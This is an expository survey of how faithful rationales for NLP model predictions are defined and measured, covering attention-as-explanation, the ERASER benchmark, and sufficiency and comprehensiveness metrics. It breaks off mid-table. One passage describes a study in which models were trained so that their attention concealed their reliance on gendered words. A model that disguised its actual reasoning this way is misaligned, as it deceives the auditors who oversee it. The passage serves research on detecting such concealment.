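# Faithful rationales for neural model predictions, and whether one method can serve every task

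## Faithful and plausible explanations

A rationale is the part of an input text offered as the reason for a neural model's prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define two distinct properties of explanations, and much later work in natural language processing (NLP) uses their definitions. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Neither definition depends on whether the prediction was correct.

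Each property can occur without the other. Take a program that writes a sentence of justification for every prediction of some model, and suppose its developers trained it on justifications that people had written. The sentences will sound like a person's reasons, because training rewarded exactly that, and nothing ties them to what the model did. For the opposite case there is a fictional film review in a follow-up paper. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a viewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was only disappointed that it was so short. A classifier wrongly labels the review negative, mostly because of the word "Iran": with "Hawaii" in its place, the label becomes positive. A highlight on "disappointed" would satisfy most readers and misdescribe the model. A highlight on "Iran" would be accurate,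 and hardly anyone would accept it as a reason to call a review negative. (It is also the highlight a developer would most want to see.)

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who has to weigh a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who takes the accompanying explanation as an account of how the model got there. Suppose the explanation lists prior convictions, but the model in fact relied on the defendant's postcode. Courts consider prior convictions, so the judge has no reason to object and the defence has nothing to contest. An odd-looking explanation would at least have made the judge hesitate.

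Their thought experiment about heat maps addresses a subtler mistake, which is to assume that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people. A heat map gives each word of the input a score for its influence on the prediction. In the thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. If the task has two labels and the model is right 80% of the time, a user who always follows the model scores 80%, while one who reverses its answer whenever punctuation is highlighted scores 100%. Yet the system picks the highlights at random, so they show what influenced the prediction only by luck. They help users because they reveal whether the model is right. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how sensible a map looks and how often the model is right will improve users' performance a little, however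 the model made its predictions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses a separate term, utility, for whether an explanation helps users reach their goals, and by that definition the heat map has high utility despite being unfaithful.

### What tests of faithfulness take for granted

Nobody can directly compare a rationale with the model's reasoning process, so every test of faithfulness uses a substitute for that comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests in use and found that they rely on three assumptions. They present these assumptions as the field's working definitions of faithfulness, without endorsing them.

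The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This lets a researcher take two models that agree in their outputs, run one explanation method on both, and reject the method if the explanations differ. It also justifies measuring how often an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. A researcher can do this by running the explanation if it is a small decision tree or a list of rules. For explanations that can't be run, people see the input and the explanation and guess the model's output, which is called forward simulation. The assumption is false in general. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time, while another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. They agree on every n, but accurate explanations of the two programs would differ, so the test would reject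 the method that produced them.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. To test an explanation method under this assumption, researchers change the input slightly, confirm that the prediction is the same, and check whether the explanation has changed. This can expose a bad method, but confirming that a method is good would require checking an enormous number of inputs. The test also suits text badly because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts. Another problem is that a model's reasons can change while its prediction stays the same. A model might call a review negative because it describes the film as "dull and badly acted". If a researcher changes "dull" to "long", the model may still call the review negative, but now because of the acting, so a faithful rationale should change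 too.

Heat maps depend on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. If it holds, deleting the highest-scoring words should change the prediction, and deleting the lowest-scoring words should not. The two standard measures of this kind are sufficiency, which is how far the predicted label's probability drops when only the rationale remains, and comprehensiveness, which is how far it drops when the rationale is removed. Ordinary language often violates the assumption. In "not bad", both words lean negative but the phrase does not. Words can also be redundant. If a review contains two damning words and either would be enough for the prediction, deleting one changes nothing, so a method that deletes words one at a time will score both at zero. Jacovi and Goldberg call the criticism of this assumption justified.

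So when an explanation fails one of these tests there are always two suspects, the explanation and the assumption.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such cases can't be settled by asking people whether the explanation looks right. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so people must be rating plausibility instead. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of true explanations to train or test against. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that rely on correct labels, because a model has reasons for its wrong predictions too, and such tests bring in people's views about what the model should have done. In the Iran example, an annotator who had to justify the correct label would mark "interesting", a word that played no part in the model's error. The rigged heat map is their reason for excluding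 users' performance on a task as a measure of faithfulness. Models that their designers call interpretable by construction must be tested too.

Forward simulation complies with the ban on human judgement, even though it uses human participants. They guess what the model will output, and the test compares their guesses with its actual output, so nobody's opinion of the explanation affects the result. But the rigged heat map would pass this test. In a task with two labels, a reader who knows the correct answer can infer the model's output from the map with certainty, because the map highlights content words when the model gave the correct label and commas when it gave the other one. Guessing the output on the same input is therefore too easy a test.

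Jacovi and Goldberg also object that researchers had mostly used these tests to find one counterexample and pronounce a method unfaithful. They expect this to succeed every time, because an explanation is an approximation that discards information, so it must depart from what the model did on some inputs. If strict faithfulness is unattainable, proving that particular methods lack it teaches very little. They want a graded notion of faithfulness that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given use. The grade could vary by model and task, so a method might be good for movie-review sentiment and poor for question answering. It could also vary by input, so that researchers trust a method only on a single text or a neighbourhood of similar texts. They leave the formal definition, which is the hard part, to others.

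### The dispute over attention

Attention is a practical example. An attention layer assigns a weight to every position in a text, with the weights summing to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. Each prediction produces these weights without extra computation. They look like a heat map of each position's importance, and many researchers read them that way.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should yield different predictions. They ran experiments on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each position already carries information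 from other words. For comparison, they used a simple encoder that handles each word on its own.

They compared the attention ranking of the words with two other rankings. One ranked words by gradient, meaning how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and the other by how much deleting the word changes the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts to 0.47 on hospital discharge summaries. With the simple encoder, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

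Then they froze the trained models and replaced the attention weights. They searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that kept a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative movie review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the output stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many inputs, the search got close to the greatest distance possible. The clearest exception was the detection of diabetes in patients' records, where a few words probably decide the positive cases, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

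The replacement experiment relies directly on the prediction assumption, because it gives two incompatible explanations for the same input and output. The comparison with single-word deletion also needs the linearity assumption. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the true measure of importance, and they acknowledged that a trained attention layer might never produce the replacement weights.

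Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, built their reply on that last point. The component that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, so anyone who replaces the weights by hand, separately for each text, is no longer studying that model. An average review in the IMDb film dataset has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces them all to one number, so more than one set of weights can probably produce the same result. They argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one.

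They also ran better-controlled tests. One replaced learned attention with equal weights everywhere. On two news datasets this barely lowered F1, a standard accuracy measure (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). Learned attention contributes almost nothing in those models, so shuffling it proves nothing, and they dropped both datasets. They then trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This test relies on the model assumption, under which two whole models that agree in their outputs but disagree in their attention count against attention as a faithful explanation. They found such models on all four remaining datasets, with about the same F1 as before and an average attention distance between 0.4 and 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. This result supports Jain and Wallace's case, although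 at any given attention distance the second model's predictions differed more from the originals than those produced with the hand-picked weights.

Their last test checked whether the weights are useful to another network. They imposed fixed attention weights on a small network that sees each word without its context. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDb |
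|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The alternative weights are much worse guides, except on anemia, where the second model's attention had stayed closer to the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter. It does capture which words matter for the task, in a form that a different network can use. But faithfulness depends on whether the original model relied on those same words, which this result doesn't establish.

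Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, addressed that question by building tasks in which they knew what a successful model had to use. In one, the model had to identify a person's gender from a short biography, and the labels came from the pronouns. A BiLSTM scored 100% with the pronouns and 63.3% without them. They then retrained it with a penalty for attending to pronouns, −λ log(1 − a), where a is the share of attention on the pronouns and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when a is zero and grows without limit as a approaches one. Attention on the pronouns fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth of a per cent, but accuracy stayed at 100%, so the model must still have been using them.

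A more realistic task was to tell surgeons from other physicians, with data skewed so that gender was a useful clue. The BiLSTM's accuracy was 96.4% both before and after the penalty, while its attention on gendered words dropped from 50.3% to 0.08%. Without those words, its accuracy was 93.3%. The trick failed for the smaller models on a sentiment task with distracting sentences added, where the penalty applied to attention on the review itself. They lost a good deal of accuracy as that attention dropped. Only the much larger BERT stayed as accurate as before, at about 90%, with almost no attention left on the review.

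To find out how the models manage this, Pruthi and colleagues took the retrained gender classifier and set its attention on pronouns to exactly zero. It was still over 99% accurate, because the recurrent layers had already copied the pronouns' information into neighbouring positions that still received attention. A simpler model without recurrence fell to about 50% under the same treatment. It had instead learned to enlarge the pronouns' vectors, so that even a tiny weight let a strong signal through. In both models the weights correctly record how much of each vector went into the sum, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of how much each word influenced the prediction.

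This argument hardly needs the model assumption or the prediction assumption, because the gap in accuracy shows independently what the model used. It is the strongest evidence in the dispute, but it comes from models trained to hide their reliance on certain words, so it should worry an auditor more than a developer inspecting an ordinary model. The study also supports the ban on human judgement. Three graduate students who looked at predictions from the physician-and-surgeon models judged that gender had influenced 66% of them when shown ordinary attention, and none when shown the manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the manipulated maps 2.67 and the ordinary ones 3.00.

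This evidence suggests that whether attention is an explanation depends on the model, the data and the task, which fits the graded notion of faithfulness well. Attention tracks other measures of importance in simple encoders but does so poorly in recurrent ones. It holds up as an explanation for positive diabetes cases. When *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the second-model test to question answering and inference, the method failed to produce models with different attention, though such models may still exist. Some researchers still defend attention as partial transparency. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does so for legal cases, and sensibly checks the claim by removing the sentences with the highest attention. But *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings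 and Filippova asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods for scoring input words already exist.

### What an explanation is faithful to

The definition of faithfulness assumes that a model has a reasoning process for the explanation to reflect. That process belongs to the model and may not match the phenomenon it predicts. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two models that predict some phenomenon equally well, only one of which mirrors the phenomenon's inner structure. Explanations of both can be perfectly faithful, and a scientist who has only the predictions and the explanations cannot tell which kind of model she has. A faithful rationale for a diagnosis therefore describes how the classifier reached it, but may not describe the disease itself.

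The harder question is whether "the reasoning process" refers to anything definite. Jacovi and Goldberg raise it and leave it open. In their follow-up, they call the original requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and restate it to say that a faithful method accurately describes causal information about how the decision came about. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition, in which a faithful explanation is a correct causal abstraction of the computation. This is a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the network, such that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part. It may leave out most of what the network computes, but the steps it names must make a difference to the answer, the answer must really depend on them, and no critical cause may be missing.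 Barez, Wu and colleagues add a fourth condition, that the steps be sound reasoning, and call the four jointly necessary. Yet they grant that a model can reason incorrectly, in which case an accurate account would have to contain the bad reasoning. The argument against requiring correct labels therefore also applies to requiring soundness.

Even without that condition, more than one causal abstraction can be correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate candidate explanations exhaustively. They found many subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour without error, several valid interpretations of a single subnetwork, and two different algorithms that both matched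 the network perfectly under intervention. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any deep network perfectly if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Its experiments found near-perfect matches even for networks with random, untrained weights. An obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, though *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a live disagreement over whether linear mappings are too permissive or too strict. A milder form of the problem appears in full-sized language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found questions on which two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each flip the model's answer.

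One response is to stop asking for the one true process and ask only that an explanation let people predict what the model will do. Méloux and colleagues discuss this as the pragmatic option. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adopt it as their principle: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered one, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

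(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Going from 80% to 86% gives 0.3, and a misleading explanation gives a negative score. The altered question closes the loophole in forward simulation. The observer already has the model's answer to the original question, and a few random content words are no help in working out what an edit will do.

The principle's great advantage is that it can be checked without deciding which internal algorithm is the real one. It is less clear what the principle measures. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same kind of test to measure usefulness, while noting that this can be seen as a special case of faithfulness. The result depends on the observer. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing their weights, and the altered question compares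 the pea with a dollar bill. The observer has to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation didn't mention. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) deals with this by counting only questions to which the explanation implies an answer. The choice of altered questions matters just as much, and Mayne and colleagues add that a good average doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case.

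A more basic objection is that an explanation might support good predictions without describing this model in particular. Mayne and colleagues tested for this and found that language models' own explanations helped observers, but explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped nearly as much. Most of the predictive value therefore did not come from access to the model's own workings. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which one can assess from outputs alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions on the computation. Successful prediction is good evidence of behavioural faithfulness but weak evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

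Rationales made of input words avoid part of this problem because they don't describe the model's internal algorithms. Whether the label changes when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran" depends only on inputs and outputs, so the answer is the same under every correct account of the network. A rationale is then a pair of predictions about the model, that its label will stay the same if only these words are left and will change if they are removed.

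## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness as measures of faithfulness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness put a number on each half of that pair of predictions. Let p(label | text) be the probability that the task model, meaning the model whose prediction needs explaining, gives to a label after reading a text. The label is always the one the model chose for the full text, right or wrong. Then

comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the rationale)

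sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | rationale only)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it removes what the model relied on, and low sufficiency, because the model's prediction hardly changes without the rest of the text. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a high score means an insufficient rationale, and some researchers reverse the scale.

Suppose a classifier reads the review "The costumes are lovely, but the plot drags and the jokes are stale" and calls it negative with probability 0.90. (The numbers here are invented.) The proposed rationale is "drags" and "stale". Given only those two words, the model still gives "negative" a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. With the two words deleted, the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The low sufficiency score and the high comprehensiveness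 score both support the rationale. Either score can also fall below zero. If the rationale were "lovely", deleting it would probably make the model more confident that the review is negative. Comprehensiveness would then be below zero, a strong sign that the word was not a reason for the label.

A method can do well on both measures by offering the whole review as the rationale. Sufficiency is then exactly zero and comprehensiveness is usually close to its maximum, so a fair comparison needs rationales of equal length. Attribution methods give every word a score, so someone has to decide where to cut. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark that made the two measures standard, offers two solutions. One is to cut at the average length of the dataset's human rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for the correct label. The other is to take the top 1,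 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), compute the measure at each length, and average the results. This average is usually called the area over the perturbation curve. If comprehensiveness at those five lengths were 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, the average would be 0.40. A ranking that puts the decisive words first does better on this average than one that puts them later.

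### What ERASER found

DeYoung and colleagues collected seven existing datasets with human rationales and converted them to a common format. The texts range from pairs of short sentences to full articles on clinical trials. The benchmark scores agreement with the human rationales separately from faithfulness, and DeYoung and colleagues considered how best to measure faithfulness an open question. They compared three ways of scoring words: attention, gradients, and LIME, which runs the model on many copies of the text with words removed and fits a linear model to the results. Random scores served as a baseline. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and then sufficiency (lower is better), averaged over rationale lengths.

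| Dataset | Average tokens | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 4,761 | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie reviews | 774 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
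| FEVER (fact checking) | 327 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 28 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 16 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

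LIME scored best on both measures in six of the seven datasets. This is less surprising given that LIME computes its scores by deleting words, and both measures also involve deleting words. Attention agreed best with the human rationales on five datasets, so the most plausible method was usually not the most faithful.

Which method looks better in the table also depends on which measure is reported. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention beats gradients on sufficiency in five of them. Gradients also beat random scores on comprehensiveness in all seven, but do slightly worse than random scores on sufficiency for BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E.

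The top two rows deserve little weight. Their models performed poorly, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47, and DeYoung and colleagues observed that different word rankings make only a marginal difference to the faithfulness scores of weak models.

They also concluded that no single off-the-shelf architecture suited all seven datasets. BERT could not handle the two with the longest documents, so they used older word vectors for those instead. A model that trained two networks together, an extractor to mark the words of the rationale and a predictor to give the label from those words alone, needed too much computation to run with BERT on the larger datasets, and one that selected whole sentences was useless where people had marked only a few words. Some of these obstacles came from the hardware and models of 2019. The mismatch between sentences and single words is more lasting, because it comes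 from what counts as a reason in each task. The three scoring methods, however, ran on every dataset without new training, although on two different underlying networks.

### Redundancy, negation and blank text

Three small cases show what each measure can miss. The numbers are again invented.

| Case | Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
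| "Tedious and lifeless", where either word is enough for "negative" | "tedious" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | "tedious", "lifeless" | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| "The acting is not bad", labelled positive | "not" | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| | "not", "bad" | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| "Thanks for fixing the date", labelled harmless by a model that also labels blank text harmless | nothing at all | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | "Thanks" | 0.00 | 0.02 |

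In the "tedious" review, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 if it sees either word and 0.20 if it sees neither. "Tedious" alone has perfect sufficiency, so that score can't show that the rationale leaves out half of the evidence. Comprehensiveness does reflect the omission, but it is misleading because it gives "tedious" the same zero that an irrelevant word would get. The two scores are more informative together. Perfect sufficiency with zero comprehensiveness means that the rationale is enough for the prediction and that something else in the text is too.

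The negation example goes wrong in the opposite direction. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full sentence, 0.50 without "not bad", and 0.10 without "not", because "The acting is bad" is clearly a complaint. Deleting "not" therefore lowers the probability more than deleting the whole phrase, so comprehensiveness ranks "not" above "not bad". Sufficiency reveals the mistake, since the model gives "positive" a probability of only 0.30 when its input is just "not".

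In the blank-text case, the model's default answer is "harmless", with a probability of 0.88 for an empty input and 0.90 for the comment. Almost any rationale, even an empty one, is therefore sufficient, and none can be comprehensive, so neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness is much use for judging the rationale.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found real cases like these among Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for personal attacks. In one comment, the annotators marked one insult and overlooked another. Their rationale had perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of 0.001. Another comment, which ended "have a good one", contained no attack, so the annotators marked nothing. The model's bias towards "no attack" was so strong that this empty rationale had a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.029 and a comprehensiveness of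 zero.

### Correcting for blank text

The correction that Carton and colleagues propose starts from the difference between the model's output on the full text and on a blank one:

N = p(label | full text) − p(label | blank text)

They count negative differences as zero. If C is comprehensiveness and S is sufficiency as defined above, their normalised versions simplify to

normalised comprehensiveness = C / N

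normalised sufficiency = 1 − S / N

Both normalised scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both. Suppose that, in the example of the review praising the lovely costumes, the model gave blank text a 0.20 probability of being negative. Then N would be 0.70, normalised comprehensiveness 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86, and normalised sufficiency 1 − 0.05 / 0.70 = 0.93. An empty rationale now gets a normalised sufficiency of 0, as it should. But normalisation can't make the scores reliable when the text barely affects the model's prediction. In the "Thanks" example, N is only 0.02, so a change of 0.01 in one probability would move the score by half the scale.

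Carton and colleagues measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human rationales on six datasets with four types of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The scores were often poor and depended heavily on the model. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but in five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. Comprehensiveness was higher with RoBERTa, between roughly 0.3 and 0.5, and very low with the simple models. This pattern would be expected if the simple models' probabilities hardly change whatever text is deleted, because almost any rationale would then score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness.

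The scores also varied by class. Before normalisation, human rationales in FEVER were much more comprehensive for claims that the evidence refuted than for claims it supported. Most of that gap came from the model's default answer, since normalisation removed it. Similar gaps for movie reviews and MultiRC remained after normalisation. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the data, but the scores for the same human rationales kept fluctuating as training continued.

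These results don't show that the measures are broken. A human rationale gives a person's reason for the correct label, and the model may have relied on something else. In one e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying down" on it in the second. Annotators marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction. With only those words, RoBERTa's confidence in the label collapsed, giving a sufficiency of 0.998. Carton and colleagues call this a failure of the metric because the two words ought to be enough. But a measure of faithfulness has to reflect what was enough for this model, and these words weren't. Their other findings do support their main warning that nobody should treat human rationales as a gold standard for machine ones.

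They also tested which of the hard cases a dataset contains by randomly deleting a growing share of each human rationale and plotting both measures. If the words are redundant, sufficiency stays good until much of the rationale is gone, while comprehensiveness falls quickly because any decisive word returned to the remaining text restores the prediction. If the words depend on one another, sufficiency gets worse quickly and comprehensiveness falls slowly, since part of the rationale has little effect by itself. The three classification datasets (movie reviews, shorter film snippets and Wikipedia comments) showed redundancy. MultiRC and e-SNLI, where the model has to relate two pieces of text, showed dependence. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, but a method that handles redundant words well could easily look faithful on sentiment tasks and fail on inference tasks.

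### Limits that differ from model to model

Blank text is one point of reference, but the attainable scores also depend on how a model combines words. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with toy models that read four words. One model outputs 0.7 if it sees the first word or the second, plus 0.3 if it sees the third or the fourth. Another adds the same amounts only if it sees both words of a pair. Both models output 1 when all four words are present. A ranking is scored by deleting the words one at a time in order of importance and averaging the four drops in output.

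The best ranking for the "or" model deletes the first pair first. The drops are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, so the highest comprehensiveness any explanation of this model can reach is their average, 0.6. In the "and" model, deleting one word from each pair brings the output to zero, so the drops are 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, and the average is 0.925. The "or" model does better on sufficiency, where lower scores are better. Its best possible score is 0.325, compared with 0.65 for the "and" model. Redundant words therefore limit the comprehensiveness that even the best explanation can reach, and words that depend on each other limit its sufficiency.

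The limits vary even in models that just add up word weights. With weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the true ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.75, and with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, it has 0.90. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, and the second scores better only because its model's weight is concentrated on fewer words.

In real classifiers the limits vary a good deal. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of deletion on very short Yelp reviews and found that the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and mediocre for the second. They therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

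normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Trying every order is infeasible for longer texts, so the search keeps only the most promising orders at each step. It takes about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

The rescaling often changed which models looked most faithfully explained. On one set of film-review snippets, Kendall's τ between the old and new sufficiency rankings of models was only 0.43. Rescaling seldom changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model, where τ was between 0.81 and 0.99. Raw scores are therefore usually safe for choosing an explanation method for a given model, but not for claiming that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared scores across models without this correction.

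A perfect normalised score still means only that the ranking is the best possible by that measure. In the "not bad" example, the order that maximises comprehensiveness puts "not" first and gives "bad" much lower priority, and that order also scores highest after normalisation.

### Scores that improve when more text remains

The measures so far either keep a word or delete it. Two methods that choose the same top five words therefore get the same score at that length, even if one scores the first word far above the rest and the other scores all five about equally. Texts with words deleted may also make the model behave erratically. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed soft versions that blank out random parts of each word's vector, by an amount that depends on the word's score. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps about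 80% of its vector in the sufficiency measure and loses about 80% in the comprehensiveness measure.

This brings back the problem that equal lengths had solved, because the attribution method's own scores now determine how much of the text is kept. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) showed this in a variant for generative language models. The variant keeps each whole word with a probability equal to its score, blanks the others, and measures how far the model's distribution over the next word shifts. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17, four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21, and a method called Value Zeroing kept only 8. Random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132 (higher is better), and six of the seven real methods scored below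 0.09. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, beat random scores, and it kept 62 words.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. They raise each score s to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the new scores average π. For example, if a text has two words with scores of 0.04 and 0.64, the average is 0.34. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.5. The ranking of the words stays the same. They repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

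With the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, as they should. Grad-ELLM, which comes from the same researchers as the correction, dropped to seventh of the eight real methods on that measure. It came first on comprehensiveness, but that result is harder to trust because random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Equalising the amount of text removes a serious bias but doesn't guarantee that the remaining differences reflect faithfulness.

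### How far the measures agree

Researchers have proposed many other measures, which can contradict one another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with four explanations for a positive label on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation scored worst of the four on sufficiency, and the one from deleting single words scored best. The two swapped places on another measure, the share of words one must delete before the label changes.

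To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues checked how often each one gave a better score to a real attribution method's explanation than to random scores for the same text. Chance would give 50%. Averaged over three datasets, the rate for comprehensiveness was 77% with BERT and 76% with a simpler convolutional network, and for sufficiency it was 74% and 75%. For the share of words deleted before the label changes, it was 68% and 64%. For a yes-or-no test of whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the label, it was only about 10%, mostly because the label seldom changes for either explanation and a tie counts as a failure. They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only about five runs of the model per text.

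That recommendation is weaker than it sounds, because telling an explanation from noise is an easy test and the measures fail it about a quarter of the time. Some of those failures may be correct results, since a real attribution method can be wrong about a particular text. When Zhao and Aletras ran the same kind of test on normalised versions of the two measures, comprehensiveness scored the real explanation as better only 39% of the time and sufficiency 35%. Their soft versions reached 53% and 46%. The two studies used different datasets and attribution methods, which may explain part of the gap. Ties probably explain another part, since the normalised formulas turn every negative drop into zero.

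A better test needs explanations that are known to be right or wrong. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such explanations, written as sentences, by changing the facts a language model has learned. One copy of the model learns that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation that fits one copy is wrong for the other. They tested seven measures on four tasks with two models, and no measure beat chance on every task with both models. On fact-checking questions, a measure that replaces the model's written reasoning with dots picked the right explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other. Scoring by the size of the change in probability worked far better than a yes-or-no verdict, again partly because of ties. The study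 did not include comprehensiveness or sufficiency, so its results don't directly apply to them, but it shows that a measure that works well on one model can work badly on another.

Agreement between measures can also be misleading, because similar measures provide little independent evidence. For image classifiers, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports that measures with similar mechanisms, such as those that delete pixels step by step, rank explanation methods similarly, while measures designed to avoid the weaknesses of those measures produce quite different rankings.

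Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders, even in a well-behaved model where adding a feature never lowers the output. Their example has four features, and each rationale names two of them. Rescaled to probabilities, the scores are:

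| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
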